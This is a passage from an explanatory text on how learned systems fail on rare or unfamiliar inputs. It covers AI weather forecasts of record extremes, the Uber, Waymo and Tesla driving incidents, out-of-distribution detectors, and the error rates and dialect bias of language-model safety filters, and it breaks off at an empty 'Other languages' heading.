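Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, define a record separately for each grid cell and calendar month. The heat record for cell s in month m is the highest temperature there in the training period:

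r(s, m) = max x(s, t), over all training times t in month m

A later temperature breaks the record if it exceeds r(s, m), so the training data contain no such value for place s and month m. Physics-based models can still apply their equations, but a neural network relies on the examples it was trained on. Reweighting those examples cannot correct this kind of covariate shift.

An event that breaks a local record may still resemble weather in the network's training data. London broke its record on 19 July 2022 with heat that is ordinary in southern Spain, and the training data included many examples from there. Experiments are needed to show whether a model can transfer what it learned from one place to another, or from weak events to strong ones.

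### Removing the strong storms from the training data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied gray swans, events that are physically possible but have never been observed. Nobody can test a model on storms that have not happened, so they removed real storms from an AI weather model's training data and tested the model on storms of a strength missing from that data.

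Sun and colleagues used FourCastNet, an early learned model whose developers had called their hurricane forecasts preliminary in *FourCastNet* (2022). It takes little computing power to train by the field's standards, though each training run took about a week on four graphics processors. They prepared five versions of the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015 and trained five models on each, 25 in all. They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. In ERA5, 988 hectopascals (hPa) roughly marks a Category 3 storm, and 970 hPa a Category 5 storm, the strongest class.

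| Training data | What Sun and colleagues removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, somewhat too weak |
| Random removal | A quarter of the data, but no strong storms | About as good as with full data |
| No strong storms | Every moment with tropical pressure below 988 hPa, also a quarter | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| One basin removed | Such moments in the Western Pacific only, or the North Atlantic only | Pressure well below 970 hPa for many storms |

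The second row is a control to check whether the third group of models did badly simply because it had less data.

The test set held 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. A typical one was Hurricane Lee, whose winds strengthened by 140 km/h in a day in September 2023. Almost all of the 255 forecasts from the models trained on the full data reached Category 5 pressure, although about a day late. Every forecast from the models trained without strong storms showed Lee weakening at first and then slowly recovering, and none had its pressure falling below 980 hPa in five days. A forecaster relying on them would have expected a moderate Category 3 hurricane and had no sign of the error.

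Across all 20 storms, these models forecast the first day of strengthening with some skill, but then the predicted strengthening slowed sharply near 988 hPa, the limit of their training data. When Sun and colleagues started the forecasts from storms already stronger than that, the models predicted they would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

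The training data for these models still included many winter storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but those examples did not help the models with tropical cyclones. The winter storms draw their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing water vapour, so the relation between wind and pressure differs between the two.

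Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean helped models forecast strong storms. Models trained without strong Western Pacific storms forecast strengthening for all 13 test storms there, and in 3 cases did about as well as the models with full data. This was the harder of the two basin tests, because the Western Pacific accounts for about half of the strong storms and the North Atlantic for only about 9%. Similarly, the learned model GraphCast forecast Dubai's record rainfall in 2024 well, possibly because similar storms had occurred elsewhere.

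The groups of models differed only in their training data, so the experiment shows what caused the failure, which a comparison of finished models cannot do. Sun and colleagues also checked another explanation, that the models had failed to learn the balance of forces in a real cyclone. Forecasts near the storm's centre violated that balance about equally with and without strong storms in training, so this did not explain the difference between the groups. The main limitation is that the experiment covers one model from 2022 and one kind of weather. Sun and colleagues expect newer models to behave similarly because they learn in a similar way, but did not test any.

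### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang and colleagues instead used records that had occurred, in a study first circulated as *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025). They compared HRES with three learned models (Google DeepMind's GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, and Fuxi) for 2018 and 2020. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records relative to the ERA5 baseline for 1979 to 2017. A single heatwave contributes many of these because each grid cell and time counts separately.

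For all weather over land in 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi had lower temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and all three learned models had lower wind errors. For record-breaking weather, HRES had lower errors than all three at almost every lead time. The gap was largest in forecasts for the next few days, which people use to decide whether to evacuate or open cooling centres.

The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. They forecast record heat as too cool and record cold as too warm, as if their predictions were limited to values near the old record. HRES also tended to underestimate heat and wind records, but by much less, and its error on cold records stayed nearly constant as the margin grew. The learned models also predicted too few records and tended to miss the same ones, so agreement between two of them is weak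 evidence that a forecast is right.

Judging forecasts only on days when a record occurred is known to reward models that exaggerate. A forecaster who predicts a heatwave every day will look excellent if only heatwave days count. Zhang and colleagues therefore also scored false alarms and looked separately at cases where the forecasts exceeded the record, and HRES still performed best.

### How the average hides the records

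The test for 2020 covers 244,450 land cells twice a day, or about 179 million pairs of place and time. Heat records make up about 1 in 1,100 of them. Suppose a model's typical error, the root mean square error, is 2°C in all conditions. If its error on heat records triples to 6°C, the overall figure becomes

√(4 × 0.9991 + 36 × 0.0009) ≈ 2.007°C

A difference of 0.007°C would be easy to overlook in a table of scores. A change that made ordinary forecasts 1% better and record forecasts three times worse would improve the overall score, and training that minimises average squared error would favour it.

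The same thing happened in the removal experiment. FourCastNet scored about equally well on global weather, tropical weather and weak cyclones whether or not its training data included strong storms. The models even predicted the paths of the strong storms comparably well. None of these measures would have revealed that the models trained without strong storms could not forecast a Category 5 hurricane. A separate score for rare events catches this problem, provided the test includes enough of them to give a stable result.

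### A dispute over the comparison

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue that Zhang and colleagues compared two different kinds of forecast. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes, while HRES predicts one physically possible outcome.

Suppose each of 100 days has a 30% chance of record heat, and nothing in the starting data shows which days will have it. The average outcome is below the record every day, so a model that predicts the average forecasts no records. A single physical simulation contains no more information, but it predicts the right number of records, about 30, though often on the wrong days.

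This is a good explanation for why the learned models predicted too few records, but a less convincing one for the size of their errors. A random pick from the same possible outcomes is on average no closer to the record than the mean of those outcomes, and it scatters more, so its root mean square error should be higher. Yet HRES did much better on records than the mean of ECMWF's own ensemble. Wessel and colleagues found that HRES was above that mean in more than 80% of record cases, while a random ensemble member would be above it about half the time. HRES must have some other advantage on records, perhaps its finer grid.

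The stronger part of their case is a new comparison between ensembles, which produce many possible outcomes instead of one average. They compared two learned models from Google, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, both raw and after a standard statistical correction, on heat over land in 2022. The Brier score in the table is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome (1 if a record occurred, 0 if not).

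| | Raw physics-based ensemble | Corrected ensemble | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead | (baseline) | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

Zhang and colleagues had expected such models to struggle with records too, since they learn from the same reanalysis, but for heat in 2022 the models did better than the physics-based ensemble. According to the earlier study, a version of GraphCast that lost to HRES in 2020 had also been trained on data up to 2021, which included the test year. This suggests that weather absent from the training data does not fully explain that study's results.

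The learned models did better than the physics-based ensemble but still missed about half the records. When Wessel and colleagues checked the forecasts against readings from 5,778 weather stations, 50–52% of records were hotter than every forecast from the learned models, compared with 62–63% for the ensemble. The study covers only one year and one variable, temperature. Temperature varies smoothly, and a heat record in one country often resembles ordinary heat in another, so success with heat does not contradict the failure with unseen cyclones. Wessel and colleagues say that they have not ruled out limits on extrapolation.

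### Training on one analysis and starting from another

A second mismatch affects learned weather models even on ordinary days. The models learn from ERA5, but ERA5 comes out days too late for a live forecast, so they have to start from ECMWF's operational analysis. *AIFS-SUBS* (Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues, 2026) calls this a distribution shift and lists the differences. ERA5 comes from an old version of the software and has a grid spacing of about 31 km, compared with about 9 km for the current operational analysis. ERA5 also takes its sea temperatures from an outside source, while the operational system updates them together with the atmosphere.

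ERA5's midnight and noon analyses also use observations from up to nine hours later, compared with three hours for the operational analysis. A test that starts a learned model from ERA5 therefore gives it the benefit of later observations that no live system could have.

ERA5 and the operational analysis disagree most about extremes. Against the same thresholds, ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records in 2022 and the operational analysis contained 795,818. Wessel and colleagues found that only 317,268 were in both, though many of the unmatched records were close together in time and place. The operational analysis has more extremes in mountains and along coasts, where ERA5's coarser grid smooths the terrain. A version of the learned model GenCast trained only on ERA5 beat the physics-based ensemble when Wessel and colleagues checked both against ERA5, but came last when they used the operational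 analysis. The rankings of the operational learned models also changed with the choice of analysis. On one measure of record heat at midnight, the physics-based ensemble beat them when ERA5 was the reference.

ECMWF reduces the mismatch by fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller, more relevant dataset. Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025), in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, describe the two stages:

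1. The model first learns to predict six hours ahead from ERA5 for 1979 to 2022, in 260,000 training steps.
2. It then trains on operational analyses from 2016 to 2022, for about 7,900 steps. The adjustments start at about a fortieth of their earlier peak size, so the model keeps most of what it learned from ERA5. In this stage it also learns to forecast from its own predictions, first 6 hours ahead and eventually 72.

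The first version of AIFS used only two years of operational analyses. Moldovan and colleagues report that the new schedule takes less compute and gives better forecasts. According to *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026), using recent years also helps because they match the present climate better and have denser observations.

Operational analyses change whenever ECMWF upgrades its software, so a fine-tuned model can become outdated too. In its second training stage, AIFS-SUBS, a version for forecasts up to six weeks ahead, uses a shuffled mix of ERA5 and operational analyses from several software versions, which should make it less dependent on any one of them. Schloer and colleagues still keep a separate version trained only on ERA5, because fine-tuning makes a model's skill depend on the source of its starting data.

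### Good cyclone tracks and weak winds

Learned models are especially good at predicting where a tropical cyclone will go. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on storms from 2025. For each forecast, they turned the predicted positions into a probability map and looked up the probability at the storm's actual position. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, did better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms with enough data, and GenCast did better for 78%. A version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 did better than the ensemble for 68% of storms from 2021 to 2023.

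Chalumeau and colleagues selected only storms that reached hurricane strength, so their test does not count predicted storms that never formed. They also cite another benchmark, TCBench, in which an American physics-based ensemble predicted tracks better than the learned ensembles. Still, the 2025 result is strong, plausibly because, as Sun and colleagues point out, a cyclone's path depends mostly on the large-scale winds around it, which are not rare even when the storm is.

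Cyclone strength is harder to forecast. In 2025, both FGN and GenCast underestimated peak winds in the first days of the forecast, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the operational analysis. Both learned models had been fine-tuned on operational analyses, yet their storms were closer in strength to those in ERA5. This suggests, but does not prove, that fine-tuning had not removed the influence of the initial training on ERA5. Because ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, a model could reproduce it perfectly and still forecast storms that are too weak.

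Scoring forecasts only in the area around cyclones helps, but it does not reliably show which model predicts peak winds better. For the storms of 2021 to 2023, GenCast and another learned model, FourCastNet 3, had nearly equal global scores. Around the cyclones, GenCast scored 3–5% better for most of the forecast period, but it underestimated peak winds more than FourCastNet 3 did in the earlier part. Emergency planners concerned with wind damage therefore need a score for peak wind.

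### Adding extremes that never happened

Since reweighting can do nothing for events that are absent from the training data, someone has to supply the missing examples.

Physics-based models can simulate storms and heatwaves worse than any on record, but waiting for one to appear by chance takes a great deal of computing. Rare-event sampling saves computing by stopping simulations that look unpromising and continuing from those that look likely to produce an extreme. A fast learned model can predict which simulations to continue, and *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) combines one with a climate model called PlaSim. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) instead started from a real storm, Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They made small changes to the starting conditions until the forecast storm turned west, as Hurricane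 Sandy did in 2012. The simulated storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa below Sandy's.

Both methods produce data that could be used for training, but neither result shows that training on such data improves a weather model's forecasts of real extremes. Synthetic storms also have to be realistic. Sun and colleagues warn that generative AI models have not yet been shown to produce physically realistic extremes beyond their training data, so using them to supply the missing extremes could run into the same problem.

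Another approach is to correct the weather model's output without changing the model. *Global Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Intensity Using Neural Weather Models* (2025) trains a second model to estimate a cyclone's strength from the first model's forecast. The versions that used full weather maps fitted their training storms well but did worse on new ones. Any such second model must also learn from past storms, so its training data, like the weather model's, lacks the strongest possible ones.

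Zhang and colleagues recommend running physics-based and learned models side by side. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), their co-author Sebastian Engelke calls physics-based models indispensable for the most extreme events. The results of Wessel and colleagues weaken that claim for extreme heat, but it still has good support for cyclone strength. A large disagreement between the two kinds of model would at least give a forecaster reason to look more closely. Most learned models need the physics-based system in any case, because it produces the analyses from which they start.

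## Driverless cars in situations their developers had not prepared for

An automated car that can't identify the object ahead has at most a few seconds to react, whereas forecasters who doubt one weather model have hours to compare it with another. The car's developers therefore have to decide in advance what it will do.

### From sensor readings to a predicted path

The software in most automated cars works in stages. Perception software turns readings from cameras and other sensors into a list of objects with positions and speeds. A classifier gives each object a type, such as vehicle or pedestrian. Prediction software estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds, and a planner picks a path and speed that avoid them. Mistakes in early stages carry over into later ones.

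Path prediction uses an object's type because a truck in a traffic lane will probably stay in it, while a pedestrian may step off the kerb. It also uses the object's track, the series of its recent positions. From two positions 0.7 metres apart, recorded half a second apart, the software can calculate the object's direction and its speed of 1.4 metres per second, an ordinary walking pace. Software that discards the earlier position can calculate neither, so it can't distinguish a person crossing the road from a person standing in it.

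### The operational design domain

A driverless car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the developer says the car should work, such as particular roads, speeds, weather and light. The developer's safety claims apply to those conditions and may not hold outside them.

A car can still fail inside its domain. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a program that reads traffic signs for a car sold in Europe. The developer promised nothing about Chinese signs, which are outside the domain, but the program may misread even a rare European sign because only a few training images show it. The program may also fail to learn a sign because the developers chose the training settings with the best overall score. An average score can be good even when the program misreads one sign, just as it was good despite the errors on record heat. A car that could drive anywhere would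 never leave its domain, but it could still misread signs.

A person or a system also has to detect when the car leaves the conditions it was designed for. The National Academies describe a car restricted to freeways in daytime and good weather. Satellite positioning can confirm that the car is on a freeway, but the car needs cameras to assess the light and check for fog. If a learned program makes these assessments, it will sometimes be wrong. Fog also makes camera images harder to interpret, so the check may be least reliable in the very conditions it is meant to detect.

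### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents but does not assign blame, had access to the car's recorded data. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence of events almost to the tenth of a second.

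The car was a Volvo SUV to which Uber had added eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Uber allowed it to drive itself on mapped routes at up to 45 mph, by day or night, in any weather except heavy rain and snow. The software could not be engaged away from a mapped route, but the human operator had to watch for other limits, such as bad weather. On the night of the crash, the road was dry and lit, the route was mapped, and the car stayed just under 45 mph. The crash therefore happened within the car's operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it was meant to drive itself.

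The car first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when it was about 350 feet (107 metres) away.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
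| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, collision imminent |

Every time the classification changed, the software treated her as a new object and stopped using her earlier positions. It treated anything classified as "other" as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would follow that lane. When a classification lasted a few tenths of a second, the software had a short record of her movement, but this evidently did not outweigh the assumption that traffic follows its lane.

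Classifying the woman as a pedestrian would have helped only partly. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it did not assume by default that they might cross. It could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's movement, but only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman as one.

The software limited deceleration to 7 metres per second squared, built up by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. Within these limits, a car at 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds if it doesn't brake. Ignoring any delay in the brakes, a correct prediction at any time in the first three seconds after detection would have let the car stop in time within these limits.

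By 1.2 seconds before impact, stopping in time would have taken harder braking than the software allowed. Uber had designed the car to suppress braking for one second in such an emergency because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, although the car did not alert her during it. If permitted braking still could not prevent the collision after that second, the car would only sound an alert and slow gradually, rather than brake hard to make the collision less severe. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

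The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off during automated driving. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the situation on a closed course with a moving dummy and a standard car. The car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

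### Design, training data and supervision in Tempe

Most of the technical failures in the NTSB's account came from Uber's design choices about how the software would handle a changed classification, what goals a pedestrian could have and when the car would brake. More training images would not have changed any of these rules. Uber also expected its cars to meet pedestrians outside crosswalks. Its operators told the NTSB that this happened routinely, and Uber trained them for it on a closed course with motorised dummies, which could also have been used to test the software. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, but even that many trips cannot rule out a rare fatal failure.

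Training data may have contributed to the unstable classification. If the classifier had seen few people pushing bicycles at night, it might well have switched between types. But none of the NTSB's findings concerns training data, so the record does not support calling the crash a case of distribution shift. The report is also inconsistent about why the software never classified her as a pedestrian. In one passage, the NTSB attributes this to the missing crosswalk, but in another it accepts that the software could identify pedestrians and treats the error as an example of how hard classification is for any automated car.

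The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. Her phone was streaming a television show. She looked down for about a third of the driving time, including from about six seconds before the crash until one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least reduce the impact.

Uber had made that inattention more likely to go unnoticed. In late 2017 it cut the crew from two people to one. It recorded video of its operators but rarely reviewed it, even though its reviews between April 2017 and February 2018 found 18 operators breaking its phone policy. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, along with the woman's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of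 testing.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also ended the one-second pause, let the car brake hard to soften a collision, restored the second operator and left Volvo's emergency braking on. In Uber's own simulation, software from September 2018 recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Because that version also classified her correctly, the simulation does not show how much keeping the tracking history would have helped by itself.

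### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. In the autumn of 2025, some of them drove past school buses that had stopped with red lights flashing and stop arms out, which is illegal because children may be crossing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation on 17 October after a case in Georgia.

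In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains the fault that led to its recall. Its cars have a feature that keeps them from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After the change, the software could calculate that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and then move the car on to clear the way.

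Waymo released this version widely in mid-September. Its monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, and its engineers identified the fault in October. Waymo installed new software on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known case. The formal recall followed in December and required no further repair. Waymo reported no collisions.

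The form leaves the field for the cause blank, but it describes the defect fairly specifically as a bad interaction between a new prediction method and an older rule. It does not include whether the method was a learned model or what data it used, and nothing in it suggests that school buses or their surroundings had changed. The available evidence therefore points to a faulty update, not distribution shift. Developers can look for such faults by replaying recorded encounters with stopped buses through each new release. The form does not describe the tests that the August version passed.

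Counts of these events differ by source. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November. School officials in Austin, Texas, counted at least 19 incidents from the start of the school year in August, according to Good Morning America. Atlanta's schools reported six, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*. These figures can't simply be added, because a citation and a school's report may concern the same event. Some of the schools' cases may also have had other causes.

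The Washington Times (2025) reported that Austin officials knew of at least three illegal school bus passings that happened after Waymo had finished installing the update, and CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* dates one of the later cases to 1 December. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined a request from the Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

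The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one later case in detail. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. Its software then prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

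In that case, a person made the immediate mistake, unlike in the recall. Waymo's design still mattered, because one wrong answer was enough to set a correctly stopped car moving again. Two days later, another Waymo car passed a bus on a special-needs route. As of 3 March 2026, the NTSB was still investigating the Austin incidents and had not determined a probable cause. NHTSA had asked Waymo to answer its questions by 20 January, according to CBT News.

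Before deciding on the recall, Waymo considered how often human drivers pass stopped school buses. The five other vehicles in Austin suggest that they do so fairly often. But the August release put the same fault in every car that received it, whereas one driver's misjudgment does not change how thousands of others drive.

### Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when needed. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It also added software that warns the driver when the cameras' view is poor, which partly checks whether the car is still in conditions it can handle.

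NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system on 17 October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine such crashes, involving one death and one injury, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no warning until just before the impact. Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

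Tesla began work on an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. The update might have affected three of the nine crashes, according to Tesla's analysis. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The crash count may be too low, because limits in Tesla's internal data and labelling prevented the company from identifying all crashes consistently.

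On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation. NHTSA (2026) puts the number of cars involved at 3,203,754, up from about 2.4 million. The latest official step found is a letter of 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). In it, NHTSA asks Tesla how far FSD can detect objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, how long it takes to recognise each condition and warn the driver, and which conditions it can't recognise. NHTSA also requests the records behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". At that date the investigation was open, and NHTSA still described the defect as alleged.

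The official record shows a pattern of crashes but not its cause. Low sun can wash out a camera image so completely that no model could find the car ahead. In that case, the remedy is another sensor or slower driving. Alternatively, the image may contain enough detail, but the model may have been trained on too few examples of glare to use it. More training data might then help, and the problem could be distribution shift. Telling these explanations apart would require the images from the crashes and information about the training data.

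### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs unlike the training data. A simple detector uses the features of a trained network, the internal numbers that it computes from each image, and takes four steps to build and run:

1. Developers store the features of the training images.
2. They take familiar images that they held out of training and measure how far each one's features are from the nearest stored example.
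3. They choose a threshold that most of these distances fall below, for instance 95% of them.
4. In use, the detector flags any image whose distance is above the threshold.

Suppose the distances of familiar images follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. Images of some unfamiliar object have a mean distance of 15 and the same spread.

| Threshold | Familiar images flagged | Images of the unfamiliar object flagged |
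|---|---|---|
| 13.3 | 5% | 80% |
| 16.2 | 0.1% | 28% |

At ten images a second, the lower threshold produces a false alarm every two seconds on average, too often for a car to brake each time. The higher threshold reduces this to one every 100 seconds but misses most images of the unfamiliar object. Uber faced a similar trade-off when it suppressed emergency braking to avoid false alarms.

Developers can measure the false alarm rate before release because they have plenty of familiar images. They would need images of the unfamiliar object to fill in the last column, and the result would hold only for that object. Setting the threshold at 95% does not mean the detector will catch 95% of unfamiliar things.

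The detector will also miss some unfamiliar objects. As the National Academies explain, a classifier learns only the features it needs to separate its training classes. If it learned to tell trucks from cars by size and outline, and no truck in its training data carried pipes sticking out behind, it may have no feature that responds to the pipes. A truck with such a load then produces almost the same internal numbers as any other truck, so the detector does not flag it. More varied training data makes this less likely, but nobody can guarantee that the data varies in every way that will matter.

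Hodge and colleagues treat detection as one part of a safety case, a documented, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. That argument depends on the car staying within its operational design domain, which a detector can check while the car is driving. Developers must also decide in advance what an alert will trigger, how to judge its seriousness and how to fix the underlying problem. Hodge and colleagues also say that detection has to cover the behaviour of other road users and the wider setting as well as the raw data. A detector that checks only individual images might not flag a clear picture of a pedestrian, even if she is in the middle of a freeway.

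### Why novelty and danger are different things

A detector that measures only unfamiliarity may miss a familiar but deadly situation, such as a child running into the road. It might also flag something harmless, such as a bus painted in colours that the training data never included.

It would probably not have prevented the failures in Waymo's recall either, because those cars had already stopped or were stopping for the school buses, and the fault lay in what the software did next. In Tesla's case, glare and fog are common enough that developers can collect examples and build a detector for them. The detector must warn the driver early enough to act.

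Nobody has reported whether a detector would have flagged the woman in Tempe. A flag would have helped little without a better response, since Uber's software already had a category for unknown objects and treated them as stationary. The National Academies recommend that a car slow down if it can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, so that it has more time to recognise the object as it gets closer. Uber's car was at about that distance when it first detected the woman, and its classification of her changed repeatedly over the next three seconds. A rule to slow down whenever the classification of a nearby object keeps changing would not have needed a separate detector.

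## Safety filters and safety tests for language models

Companies that run chatbots face the same trade-off between false alarms and misses as the makers of a car's detector. They use example data in safety filters and in pre-release safety tests. A safety filter is a classifier that runs alongside the chatbot and flags harmful requests, harmful answers or both. A pre-release safety test is a set of prompts that developers give a new model to predict how it will behave in use. Both rely on the examples resembling real traffic.

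Many filters are language models themselves. Llama Guard, a family of filters from Meta, reads a request or an answer and first outputs "safe" or "unsafe". Developers can use the probability of that word as a score. *TWGuard* (2026), which describes a filter adapted to Taiwan, reports that false alarms in live use can make a service much worse for its users and raise maintenance costs.

### False alarms when harmful requests are rare

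Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, and 1 in 10,000 is harmful. Its filter catches 90% of the harmful requests and flags 1% of the harmless ones, which is its false positive rate.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are correct, a positive predictive value of 0.9%. Low prevalence causes this, as in the screening example, but the effect here is far more extreme. Catching all 100 harmful requests would raise the value only to 1.0%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the filter could flag no more than 90 harmless requests, or about one in 11,000.

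Few test sets are large enough to measure such a low rate. On 2,400 harmless prompts, a filter that good would most likely raise no false alarms, but one with three times the false alarm rate would have about an even chance of raising none.

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption, but real rates can be of that order. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used an automated grader to count disallowed answers in ChatGPT conversations. The grader found harassment in 63 of every 100,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.4, violent content in 14 and extremist content in 5.

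### English dialects

In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested filters that check written requests to image generators. They took 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless requests in standard American English and had a language model rewrite each one in five dialects. The rewrites changed the wording but not the requested picture or the correct label, which makes this a case of covariate shift. The table compares NSFW-T, an open-source filter, with OpenAI's moderation service.

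| | NSFW-T: harmless flagged | NSFW-T: harmful missed | OpenAI: harmless flagged | OpenAI: harmful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 28.4% | 0.2% | 70.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 11.9% | 0.1% | 73.1% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 23.9% | 0.2% | 71.8% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 25.9% | 0.3% | 71.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 30.6% | 0.2% | 70.2% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 26.8% | 0.2% | 74.6% |

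NSFW-T flags any request that scores above 0.5. It scored a request for a photograph of an unmade bed at 0.07 in standard English and 0.69 in African American English. It also missed fewer harmful requests in African American English, but only because its scores rose by about the same amount for harmful and harmless requests, which has much the same effect as lowering the threshold. OpenAI's service rarely flagged harmless requests in any dialect, but in most dialects it missed slightly more harmful requests than in standard English. It missed many harmful requests even in standard English, perhaps partly because its definition of harm is narrower than the benchmark's.

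Kim and colleagues tested whether the filters were reacting to unfamiliar text in general. They added random typos to the standard requests until, on a numerical measure of similarity, they differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did. Typos that matched Chicano English on this measure lowered NSFW-T's false positive rate by 0.1 percentage points, while the dialect itself raised it by 28 points. So distance from familiar text did not predict the errors.

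They then trained a filter of the same type on different mixtures of data. When trained only on standard English, it had an average accuracy of 95%, but its accuracy for the worst group (either the harmful or the harmless requests in one dialect) was 68%. Its false positive rate in dialects differed from the rate in standard English by an average of 11.5 points. This gap shrank to 5.2 points when 0.5% of the training examples were in dialect, and to 0.1 points when 1% (about 40 examples) were. Training on equal shares of all six varieties removed the gap.

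This is encouraging, but the task may have been unusually easy. The harmful requests came from one collection and the harmless ones from a set of photo captions, so a filter could have scored well by learning to tell the two collections apart. The dialect was also machine-generated, and no native speakers checked it. Real dialect data is scarce. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), African American Language makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets.

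More data also does not help if the labels are wrong. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews work by Sap and colleagues, who found in 2019 that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Annotators called fewer of these tweets offensive when the researchers told them the likely dialect. As with the X-ray labels, a test labelled by the same annotators would not reveal their mistakes.

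### Other languages

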